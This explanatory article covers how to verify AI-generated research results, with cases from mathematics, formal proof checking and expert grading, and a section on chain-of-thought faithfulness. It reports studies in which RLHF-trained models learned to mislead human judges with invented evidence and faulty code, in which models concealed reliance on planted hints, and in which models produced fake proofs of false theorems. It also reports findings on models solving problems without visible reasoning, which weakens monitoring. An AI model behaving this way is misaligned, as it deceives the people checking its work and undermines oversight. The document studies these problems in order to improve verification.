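# Verifying AI-generated research claims beyond the plausibility of their reasoning

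## What is there to check in a research result produced by AI?

Verifying AI-generated research means finding out whether a result that an AI system produced deserves belief. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on text that write answers piece by piece, and agents, which are language models given tools and left to work through a task over many steps. By late 2026 these systems were producing proofs of open mathematical problems, statistical analyses and complete papers. Much of the best evidence on how to check such work comes from mathematics, because mathematicians can check the same result in several ways and compare which errors each method reveals.

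When people call a result "verified", they may mean that its conclusion follows from the axioms, or from the data and the statistical method. They may mean that the statement or analysis that was checked is the one the paper describes. They may also use the word to cover novelty and importance, although a correct proof can establish a theorem that is already known or uninteresting. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, argue for keeping separate records of what a work claims, whether the evidence supports it and whether it is useful to anyone, because a single rating would not distinguish the three.

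Two episodes from 2026 show that a result can be correct but less valuable than it first appears. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that a second AI system translated the proofs into a form a computer could check. One of the problems, number 397, had already been an exam question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Then in July a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Under the conjecture, a map given by polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. A counterexample is easy to check by computing the determinant and showing that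 the map sends two different points to the same place, and a computer check confirmed this one within a day. But the counterexample is in three dimensions, and Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

### Refereeing, mechanical certification and replication

Referees are experts who judge research in their field, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. They assess whether the argument holds and give an opinion on whether the result is new and worth having.

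In mechanical certification, a program checks every inference in a formal proof before accepting it. Someone first has to write both the statement and the proof in the language of a proof assistant, the best known of which is Lean. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the proof. Lean users take most of their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of undergraduate mathematics and a good deal beyond.

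Replication applies to the empirical sciences and means testing a finding again with independently gathered evidence. Zong and Zhang distinguish it from reproduction, which means getting the reported result again from substantially the same data and procedure. A reproduction can expose an error in the code, but if the original sample was biased, the reproduced result will be biased too.

These checks used to be slow even when there was little to check. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired proof was eventually more than 500 pages long. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that it was not formally verified until November 2026.

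### Claim, artefact and verdict

The easiest of these matters to overlook is whether the thing checked is the thing claimed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes every check as involving three objects. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is the output, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it can't ensure that the artefact matches the claim, because it receives only a translation of the claim. In AI-produced work, the AI has usually done the translating.

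Eigner and colleagues tried out their method on the claim that the largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ, for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The derivative is (1 − x)e⁻ˣ, which is positive below x = 1 and negative above it, so the maximum is f(1) = 1/e = 0.36788… Whether the claim is true depends on whether "0.37" is meant as an exact or a rounded value. Eigner and colleagues therefore wrote two artefacts, one stating that the maximum is exactly 37/100 and the other that it lies between 0.365 and 0.375, and put both through three programs. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic calculation, refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a package for numerical and symbolic work, found the value at x = 1 but could not show that the function goes no higher elsewhere, so it returned "inconclusive" for both.

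All of those verdicts are correct, but a reader told only that "Lean verified the maximum" does not know which version of the claim Lean verified. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until the check passes will tend to end up with the rounded version, whether or not the author meant that one.

The same thing happens in statistics, and in more places. Suppose a paper reports that group B scored higher than group A. The artefact is a script that loads a data file, drops some rows and runs a test. The verdict is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. "Higher" might mean a higher average or a tendency to rank higher, and the tests for these can give different results. The statistical toolchain that Eigner and colleagues describe, but have not yet evaluated, runs both tests when the plan does not name one. It also does every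 calculation in both Python and R, and for the simpler quantities requires the answers to match to about one part in a million.

A match of that kind is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but not that the analysis was appropriate. If someone removed the lowest scorers in group B before saving the file, both programs will return the same misleading number. Or suppose the researcher measured twenty unrelated outcomes and reported only the one that was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one of twenty is significant by luck alone is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the p-value in the paper does not reflect this.

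Eigner and colleagues call an artefact faithful to a statement when the two have the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion, down to the quantitative details. For a theorem, this includes the order of phrases like "for every" and "there exists"; for a statistical finding, it includes the population, the test and any correction for multiple comparisons. Argument fidelity also requires the artefact to follow the author's route to the result. This is necessary for checking whether the proof printed in the paper works, but not for checking only whether the theorem is true.

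### The release of October 2026

All of this is more pressing now that results arrive faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, all written by an unreleased internal model. They fall into 372 families, each a group of papers around one problem or result, and Liu puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. The families span 17 disciplines, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). The online catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the most in theoretical computer science, with 40 families and 73 papers, followed by combinatorics, with 37 families and 50 papers.

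*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented only 63% of the 372 families as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About a fifth of the families are counterexamples, which tend to be easier to check than general proofs.

Published figures for the share of results that came with a machine-checked proof differ, mostly because people counted different things. Leech and colleagues, writing on 10 October, put the share at 42% of the families' main results, and Eigner and colleagues take the same figure from OpenAI's repository. Actu Alt Plus counted manuscripts two days earlier and found 162 of 722, or 22%. The two counts probably nearly agree, since 162 is 44% of the 372 families and most families contain papers besides the one with the main result. In November Quanta Magazine wrote of "about a third" of the results, without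 specifying what it counted.

The 45% figure sometimes cited beside the 42% is, in the analysis by Leech and colleagues, the proportion of problems that OpenAI's model solved in an earlier announcement, not a rival or updated count. The comparable figure for October is 372 out of about 4,000, or roughly 9%, and it is lower still if only full solutions count. At release, well under half of the main results had formal proofs, though that share should rise because OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. OpenAI also warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and by the next day it had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

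### What it costs to produce a result and what it costs to check one

The results were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the computing equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues convert the three hours, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000 per result. Some results cost more, including a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (which govern how the prime numbers are spread out) that did not come from the standard procedure. The average may also leave out failed attempts. But even if all 4,000 problems cost as much as the successes, the total would be around 12,000 hours, or $400,000 to $4 million at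 those prices.

In *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the release, Xie (2026) found that some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages, with nested limits and many parameters, and that a reader may have to trace a single mechanism across many sections. No referee had passed any of them, and the repository's catalogue of formal proofs listed their review status as "unchecked". If an expert could check each manuscript in one working week, which is surely optimistic for the long ones, one person would need about fifteen years to get through all 722. The work can be shared, but only among people who know the subject, and there may be few of them for a specialised problem.

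Reading a paper is also not always enough to verify its result. One 62-page manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when they wrote. A referee who approved every line would have established only that the theorem holds if the manuscripts containing those two results are correct.

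Xie's survey covers 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are well known. Xie had an AI system do the initial reading of each one. The survey was meant to extract reusable ideas, and Xie states explicitly that it does not certify the proofs; nobody ran the Lean files for it. This is a sensible way to decide what to read first, but it leaves nearly all of the checking to be done.

The time needed to produce a formal proof is falling very quickly. In September 2026 a team of AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by 9 November the company could do the same job in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reported. If that continues, a missing formal proof may soon take little time to supply. Comparing the claim with the artefact is harder to speed up. When Leech and colleagues published their analysis, four days after the release, no one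 had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Empirical papers are harder still to verify, because a kernel can check a deduction but not whether the data came from the stated source.

Outside mathematics, the strain shows up in the number of papers waiting for referees. NeurIPS, a main machine learning conference, received 9,467 submissions to its main track in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and Zong and Zhang note that the 2025 round needed more than 20,000 reviewers. The figures show that refereeing was already taking an enormous amount of expert time before papers could be produced in bulk. They are not evidence that AI wrote the extra papers, since the field was growing anyway and the count starts well before language models could draft a passable article. Zong and Zhang use the term "verification debt" for the backlog that builds up when claims arrive faster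 than a community can examine them. They propose ways to share out the work, but they also observe that good presentation has become a poorer guide to which results are reliable, because good prose, neat figures and plausible citations now take almost no effort to produce.

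## Why is a convincing argument weak evidence that a result is true?

A convincing argument supports its conclusion only to the extent that true conclusions come with convincing arguments more often than false ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, puts numbers on this. Let T mean that a claim is true, and let C mean that its argument convinces a competent reader who has followed it without verifying every step. Once the reader has seen C, the probability of T is

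P(T | C) = P(C | T) × P(T) / [P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)]

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and that 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones come with convincing arguments. The reader is then convinced by 95 true claims and 540 false ones, so a convincing claim is true about 15% of the time. If 90% of the false claims look convincing, only 95 of the 905 convincing claims are true, or about 10%, which is almost the same as the share of all claims that are true. A check that passes 95% of true claims and only 1% of false ones would pass 95 true claims and 9 false ones, so a claim that passes is true about 91% of the time.

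| Evidence | If 10% of claims are true | If 90% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| Convincing, where 60% of false claims are too | 15% | 93% |
| Convincing, where 90% of false claims are too | 10% | 90% |
| Passes a check that 1% of false claims pass | 91% | 99.9% |

True claims pass 95% of the time in every case, so the cases differ only in how often false claims pass. The likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate for true claims divided by the pass rate for false ones, measures the strength of the evidence. It is 95/60, or about 1.6, for the first kind of reading, barely above 1 for the second, and 95 for the strict check. Multiplying the prior odds that a claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after it passes.

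How much a convincing argument adds to a passed strict check depends on whether the reader and the check tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, about 90 true claims and 5 false ones survive both, and the probability that a claim is true rises from 91% to 94%. But whatever fools the check may also make an argument read well. If all nine of the false claims that pass the check are also convincing, the probability stays at 91%, the same as with the check alone.

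### How false arguments come to look convincing

Good writing used to be some evidence of good mathematics, because the same person had to do both. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and stress the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". A language model learns the style of proofs from an enormous number of examples, and it can write in that style even when a step doesn't follow from the one before.

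Training on human approval can make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model towards answers that the program scores highly. Raters prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, but otherwise they reward whatever looks correct.

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right, and compared answers from before and after the training. The tasks were answering questions about a long passage and programming, and the researchers knew the correct answers to both. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage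 points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. On the reading task, the trained models would invent or cherry-pick evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the training raised P(C | not T) and left P(T) about the same. The models in the experiment were small by today's standards, and the judges were in a hurry, unlike a referee with a month to spend on a paper. Developers have since trained models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, so raters' preferences don't affect that part of the training. But rewarding correct answers does not guarantee correct arguments. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, cites work from 2025 showing that models graded only on their final answers get credit for correct answers reached through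 invalid steps. Koren also cites BrokenMath, a 2025 test in which Petrov and colleagues asked models to prove theorems altered to be false. The strongest model they tested, which newer models may well outperform, supplied a "proof" about 29% of the time, and the remedies they tried lowered that rate without eliminating the problem.

Selecting the best of several attempts can also make a convincing argument weaker evidence, even without any training. Suppose an attempt to prove a false statement looks convincing only one time in five, so that a convincing argument from a single attempt is fairly good evidence. If a system makes ten independent attempts and shows only the most convincing one, the chance that the reader sees a convincing argument for the false statement rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The reader can't tell from that one proof that the system made nine other attempts.

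Repeated attempts can make even a strict check unreliable. If a check wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts, and its mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, then a false claim attempted ten times will pass at least once almost 10% of the time. In the example with 1,000 claims, about 86 false claims would pass along with nearly all of the 100 true ones, and the share of passing claims that are true would fall from 91% to about 54%. So a reader needs to know how many attempts there were as well as what the check was. Mechanical certification is attractive partly because a checker that makes no such random mistakes does not have this problem.

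Announcements of AI-generated results often omit the number of failed attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published at the start of August 2026, presented a selection of results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The omission matters less for these ten results because they came with formal proofs in Lean, and a valid formal proof stays valid however many failures preceded it. Someone still had to compare the formal statements with the open problems, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, and none of the ten had been through peer review. Without the number of failures, it is also hard to estimate how often the same model is right when there is no formal proof to check.

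### One wrong sign

A small error can invalidate a proof, as it did in the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026. The mistake was a +1 that should have been a −1. According to Retraction Watch, it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces called abelian varieties, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture asks whether certain topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind.

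A toy example, much simpler than the withdrawn argument, shows how one wrong sign can invalidate a long proof. Suppose a proof needs a nonzero quantity that a certain symmetry leaves unchanged. A standard way to get one is to average some quantity A with the result of applying the symmetry to A. If the symmetry multiplies A by +1, the average is (A + A)/2 = A, and the proof can continue. If the symmetry actually multiplies A by −1, the average is (A − A)/2 = 0. The next twenty pages then depend on a quantity that is zero, although every sentence in them may follow correctly from the assumption that it is nonzero.

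The correct and incorrect versions of such a proof differ by one character, so they are about equally convincing to anyone who doesn't recompute that character. For those readers, however expert, the likelihood ratio from reading the proof is close to 1. The same construction appears in three manuscripts that build on one another, but this adds little support because the two dependent papers inherited the mistake.

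A failed proof does not refute its theorem. Belief in the theorem should return to roughly where it was before the proof appeared, perhaps a little lower because a capable system looked for a sound proof and did not find one. In the illustrative numbers, that means about 10%, not zero. Refuting a theorem requires a counterexample, as was found for the Jacobian conjecture, or a proof of the opposite. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was true even while nobody had a complete proof of it. According to Live Science, Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair.

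The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts when it withdrew the three papers. The revisions included repairs to proofs, corrections to statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an update to an outdated citation. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI would correct errors where possible and otherwise withdraw papers, calling this an iterative process like that of any research manuscript. This is a fair description of how mathematicians handle preprints. But 17 changed manuscripts out of 722 is not an error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the others in a day.

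### What experts found when they graded the proofs

First Proof provides a better estimate. In this project, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own work. The mathematicians have already solved the problems but haven't published the solutions, so a system can't look them up.

*First Proof* (2026) introduced the first batch of ten questions in February as an informal experiment. The organisers posted encrypted answers, let anyone try the problems for a week, and did not grade the attempts. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in such specialised areas is "hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then took one back, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The company had full access to the model and every reason to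 be careful, but it still found at least one wrong proof convincing.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited thirty expert referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had refereed. The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten problems eventually used. Four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten without human help, and they produced 39 solutions. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it.

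For seven of the ten problems, the referees rated at least one solution "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions. One system impressed the referees with a new approach to a problem about stochastic partial differential equations, which describe processes subject to random disturbances. None of the systems made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

Abouzaid and colleagues found from the referees' reports that the AI systems tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps, which helps explain why wrong proofs convince people. Sometimes a system wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result. A reader who samples a few passages from such a proof will mostly land on the careful parts. Their detail shows that the system can do routine work, but the difficult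 steps may still be wrong.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test set from 16 of the second-batch solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, and counts 24 errors in total, an average of fewer than two per flawed proof. The set is not a fair sample, because it excludes every solution from one system whose proofs each contained many errors. Still, it shows that a research-level proof can fail because of one or two steps in an otherwise sound document.

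Convincing text was also cheap to produce. One query per problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the paper on one of the competing systems. GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems the paper analyses. ProofCouncil, which makes many calls to language models, cost about $350 per problem and solved six. Both cost far less than paying two or three specialists to read the result.

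The organisers released the results of the third batch on 14 October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the problems now had human proofs of up to twelve pages, and thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, which allowed for small, easily fixed errors. A system that declined to answer got zero, so it could score higher by declining than by submitting a bad proof that an expert would have to read.

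*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the number of correct solutions out of ten: 9 for ProofCouncil, 7 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 4 for MerLean, 3 for Siege (which runs on Claude Opus 5.5) and none for Humanize, an open-weight system. Siege declined to answer five problems, so although it solved only 30% of the ten, 60% of the solutions it submitted were correct. The 60% figure is the useful one for someone judging a proof that Siege submitted.

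These scores provide the starting probability that the illustrative example had to assume. It ranges from zero to 90% depending on the system, so knowing which system wrote a proof may be more informative than reading it quickly. The scores don't show a simple trend over the year, because both the problems and the scoring changed between batches, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling them. Ten problems is also a small sample. And every First Proof problem has a fairly short solution that a human has already found, while an open conjecture has no known proof and may turn out to be false.

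### The most finished-looking output was the least checked

Koren's *Theorist Toolbox* reports a small comparison from economic theory, where researchers rarely have formal proofs. Koren gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same open problem under three working methods. The problem concerned grades, which mix a student's ability with the difficulty of the course. Economists had proposed a statistical correction for this, and Koren asked for a system of incentives that would encourage students to choose informative courses or instructors to grade faithfully.

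In the simplest method, the model wrote a complete proof in one pass, under strict style rules that required it to show every step, leave no gaps, and avoid the word "clearly". This produced six results in clean prose, without a numerical test or a second opinion. In another method, a different model, OpenAI's Codex, tried to refute what Claude proposed, and Koren decided which objections were genuine. In the most elaborate method, several AI agents worked as a research team and had to mark every unproved step, and a reviewer approved or rejected each part.

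Codex's objections overturned three of Claude's claims. Claude had said, for example, that a correction to the grades would remove students' incentive to game the system in any sample of data. Codex produced a counterexample with two students and two courses, which showed that the claim held only on average. Claude had also said that a scheme of payments to instructors would balance its budget, which turned out to be impossible. Koren notes that all three errors were plausible and consistent with the surrounding argument, and that an author could easily miss them even on a careful rereading.

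The team's reviewer rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading. The scheme scored an instructor's report against a quantity that did not depend on what the instructor had observed, so reporting the same average value every time scored higher than reporting honestly. In a worked case with five students and four courses, the constant report scored −1.130 and the honest one −1.348. The team kept the scheme in its paper as a negative result, next to a list of steps that still lacked proofs.

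The single pass looked the most finished of the three outputs but had received the least checking. Koren does not report that its theorems are false, but nobody had tried hard to break them. The study covers one problem with one operator, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper is unverified. Part of the contrast was inevitable, because one method came with rules for polished prose and another with instructions to display every gap. Still, the marks that made the team's paper look unpolished showed readers where it might be wrong, and editing them out would have made the paper more convincing but less informative. A reasoning transcript, if one comes with the paper, is more text from the same source and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

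### When the producer is usually right

A good objection is that people believe a respected mathematician's new theorem before anyone has checked it, and they are usually right to, because such mathematicians rarely announce false theorems. If an AI system earns a similar record, its plausible arguments deserve similar trust.

ProofCouncil produced nine correct solutions out of ten in First Proof's third batch, which is the start of a track record. If about 90% of its proofs are right, a new proof on a similar problem deserves a good deal of confidence before anyone has read it.

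But nearly all of the confidence comes from the track record. If the record puts the probability that a claim is true at 90%, and we again assume that 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones come with convincing arguments, then by Bayes' rule a convincing argument raises the probability only to 93%. The record itself exists only because experts graded the earlier proofs.

A strong model can even be more reliable than the person checking it. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and the human solution 95% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the model about 72% of the time. These numbers are again illustrative, but they suggest that a checker who finds a discrepancy should review both calculations before marking the model wrong.

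A system's record on one kind of problem may not carry over to another. The final answer to a calculation can be right even when some of the reasoning is wrong, but a proof has to be right at every step, so a system with an excellent record on calculations may do much worse on proofs. A record on problems that people have already solved is also a poor guide to performance on open ones.

Even a producer that is right 98% of the time will make several errors in hundreds of results. If the main results of OpenAI's 372 October families were each right with that probability, about seven would be wrong, and reading for plausibility would be a poor way to find them. The risk is greater when results build on one another. If a theorem depends on ten earlier results, each independently 98% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 82%, and the theorem's own proof could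 still be wrong.

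## Does the AI's reasoning transcript show why the result should be believed?

A reader who can't check a proof may hope to learn something from the model's chain of thought. Current models usually write a long one before they answer, trying ideas, testing cases and abandoning dead ends. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final output. The text therefore contains information that the answer lacks, but that information isn't necessarily a reason to believe the answer.

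People use "the AI's reasoning" for several texts. The raw chain of thought is everything the model wrote before its answer. AI companies often show users only a summary, which may come from a second model that makes its own mistakes. The finished argument is the proof or paper the model wrote for readers. False starts, guesses and borrowed ideas mostly appear in the raw text. A summary may omit them, and a finished proof almost always does, as human proofs do.

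A transcript is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer, and sound if its reasoning supports the answer. It can have either property without the other. Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, which is 10,000. If the model pairs the numbers from the two ends (1 + 199, 3 + 197 and so on), gets fifty pairs that each add up to 200, and writes down those steps, the transcript is both faithful and sound. If the model instead reproduces 10,000 from its training data and adds the pairing argument afterwards, the transcript is still sound but unfaithful.

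Or the model may add up the first few odd numbers, notice that the totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16, guess that the pattern continues, and report that as a guess. This transcript is faithful, but it doesn't prove what the hundredth total is. Now suppose the user mentions that the answer is probably 9,900. The model adopts that number and writes that there are 99 odd numbers from 1 to 199, with an average of 100. The reasoning is unsound because there are 100 of them, and it's unfaithful because it leaves out where the 9,900 came from.

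Anyone who only wants to know whether a result is right can check the finished argument and ignore whether the transcript is faithful, meaning whether it shows how the model actually reached its answer. A human proof is still valid if the mathematician guessed the theorem first and worked backwards. Faithfulness matters when the reader has to take something on trust. If a transcript contains the sentence "I tested this on 10,000 cases and found no exceptions", its value depends on whether the model ran the test, which only a record of the program's output can settle. Faithfulness also matters for predicting how a system will do on the next problem, since a model that recalled its last answer may not be able to recall the next one.

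### How researchers measure faithfulness

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the mechanisms the model actually used. Those mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour. One test is to ask a model both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" If it answers "yes" to both, with a different argument each time, something other than the arguments probably produced the answers.

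The best-known experiments plant a cause and then look for it in the transcript. Chen and colleagues used this design in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The model first answers a multiple-choice question normally and picks, say, B. It then gets the same question with a hint that favours a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is

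(switches to the hinted option where the transcript acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

The six kinds of hint included the professor's opinion, a fake answer key in the question's metadata, a claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key.

In the Anthropic experiment, as Young reports it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had followed it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful transcripts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length and detail were not evidence that a transcript was faithful. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for exploiting hints, the model exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

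Those models are now old, and Young's results vary much more. In 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the Anthropic experiment. Young worded the hints more explicitly, which may explain some of the difference.

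The method of judging the transcripts also affects the result. The 69.7% comes from asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When Young searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A transcript can mention the professor and then give some other reason for choosing C, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as faithful. So a faithfulness percentage doesn't mean much without the hints and the judging rule used to produce it.

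The kind of hint also mattered. Claude judged that models acknowledged the claim of a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. This matters for research because someone who asks a model to prove a conjecture has usually told it which conclusion to reach, which is closer to giving it the professor's opinion than the stolen key.

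Hint experiments test whether a transcript reports one planted cause, but a model could mention the hint and misreport everything else. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues instead cut transcripts short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the model's answer changed, an approach Young also describes. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. The results differed substantially from task to task, so a faithfulness rate from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to long proofs.

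### Hard problems solved without written working

Transcripts arguably deserve more trust on hard problems. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing anything down, its written working must have played some part in the solution, just as someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head must rely on their working on paper. The more a model can do without writing, the fewer problems this argument covers.

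Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and their co-authors measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They used 43 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and constrained the output so that a model had to answer without any reasoning first. To measure difficulty, they used the time a person takes to solve each question with pencil, paper and a calculator. Some of these times came from real people, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, they then fitted a curve of the form

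P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

where t is the human solving time and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The curve passes through 50% where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the model's time horizon without visible reasoning. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Ward and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, though the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days.

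The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has since found a much larger jump. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model in the same tests had reached about six minutes. Both times are estimates, but the increase is large. They aren't directly comparable with the three minutes for GPT-5.5, which came from a broader mix of questions and different people.

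Further progress will probably push the figure up. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links the ability to solve problems without written reasoning to lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Developers work hard to lower it because doing so makes models better at nearly everything. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to the models' architecture had the same effect.

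None of this shows that models hide their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say they measured how much a model could do unseen, and they note that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. But these results do weaken the argument from hard problems. A research paper is still far more than 40 minutes' work for a student, so the transcript of a long proof probably contains much of the reasoning that led to it. But a model may well be able to prove a single lemma without writing anything down, and the transcript may then contain an explanation that the model wrote after it had the answer, or no explanation at all.

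### Which gaps in a discovery claim would a full transcript fill?

A transcript is more useful for checking whether a language model found a proof by its own reasoning than for checking whether the conjecture is true. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) examines such claims of AI discovery. It starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be open to disproof, and argues that many reports fail this test because they disclose too little. Readers can't tell whether the result is new, the model may have changed since the discovery, and the reports leave out the failed attempts and the researchers' conversation with the model.

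A full transcript would do little to establish novelty. Companies train models on large private collections of text that outsiders can't search, and the result may already be there in another language or a different formulation. A transcript might show that the model looked up a paper while working, but it may show no sign of a theorem the model absorbed in training. A literature search can catch cases that a transcript can miss, such as the Erdős problem that had already been a question in a Chinese selection test. Mossel gives an example from chemistry. In 2023 researchers reported that an AI system called GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Experts later showed from the structures alone, without any record of how the system had found them, that many were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.

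A transcript also may not be enough to repeat an experiment, because companies continually update their models. Mossel points out that even the original team, with a complete transcript, may be unable to do it. Someone would have to keep a fixed copy of the model and let others use it. Being unable to repeat the experiment hardly matters for a theorem, because people can check the proof without running the model again, but it matters a lot for a claim such as "this model can solve problems of this kind", which one successful transcript can't establish.

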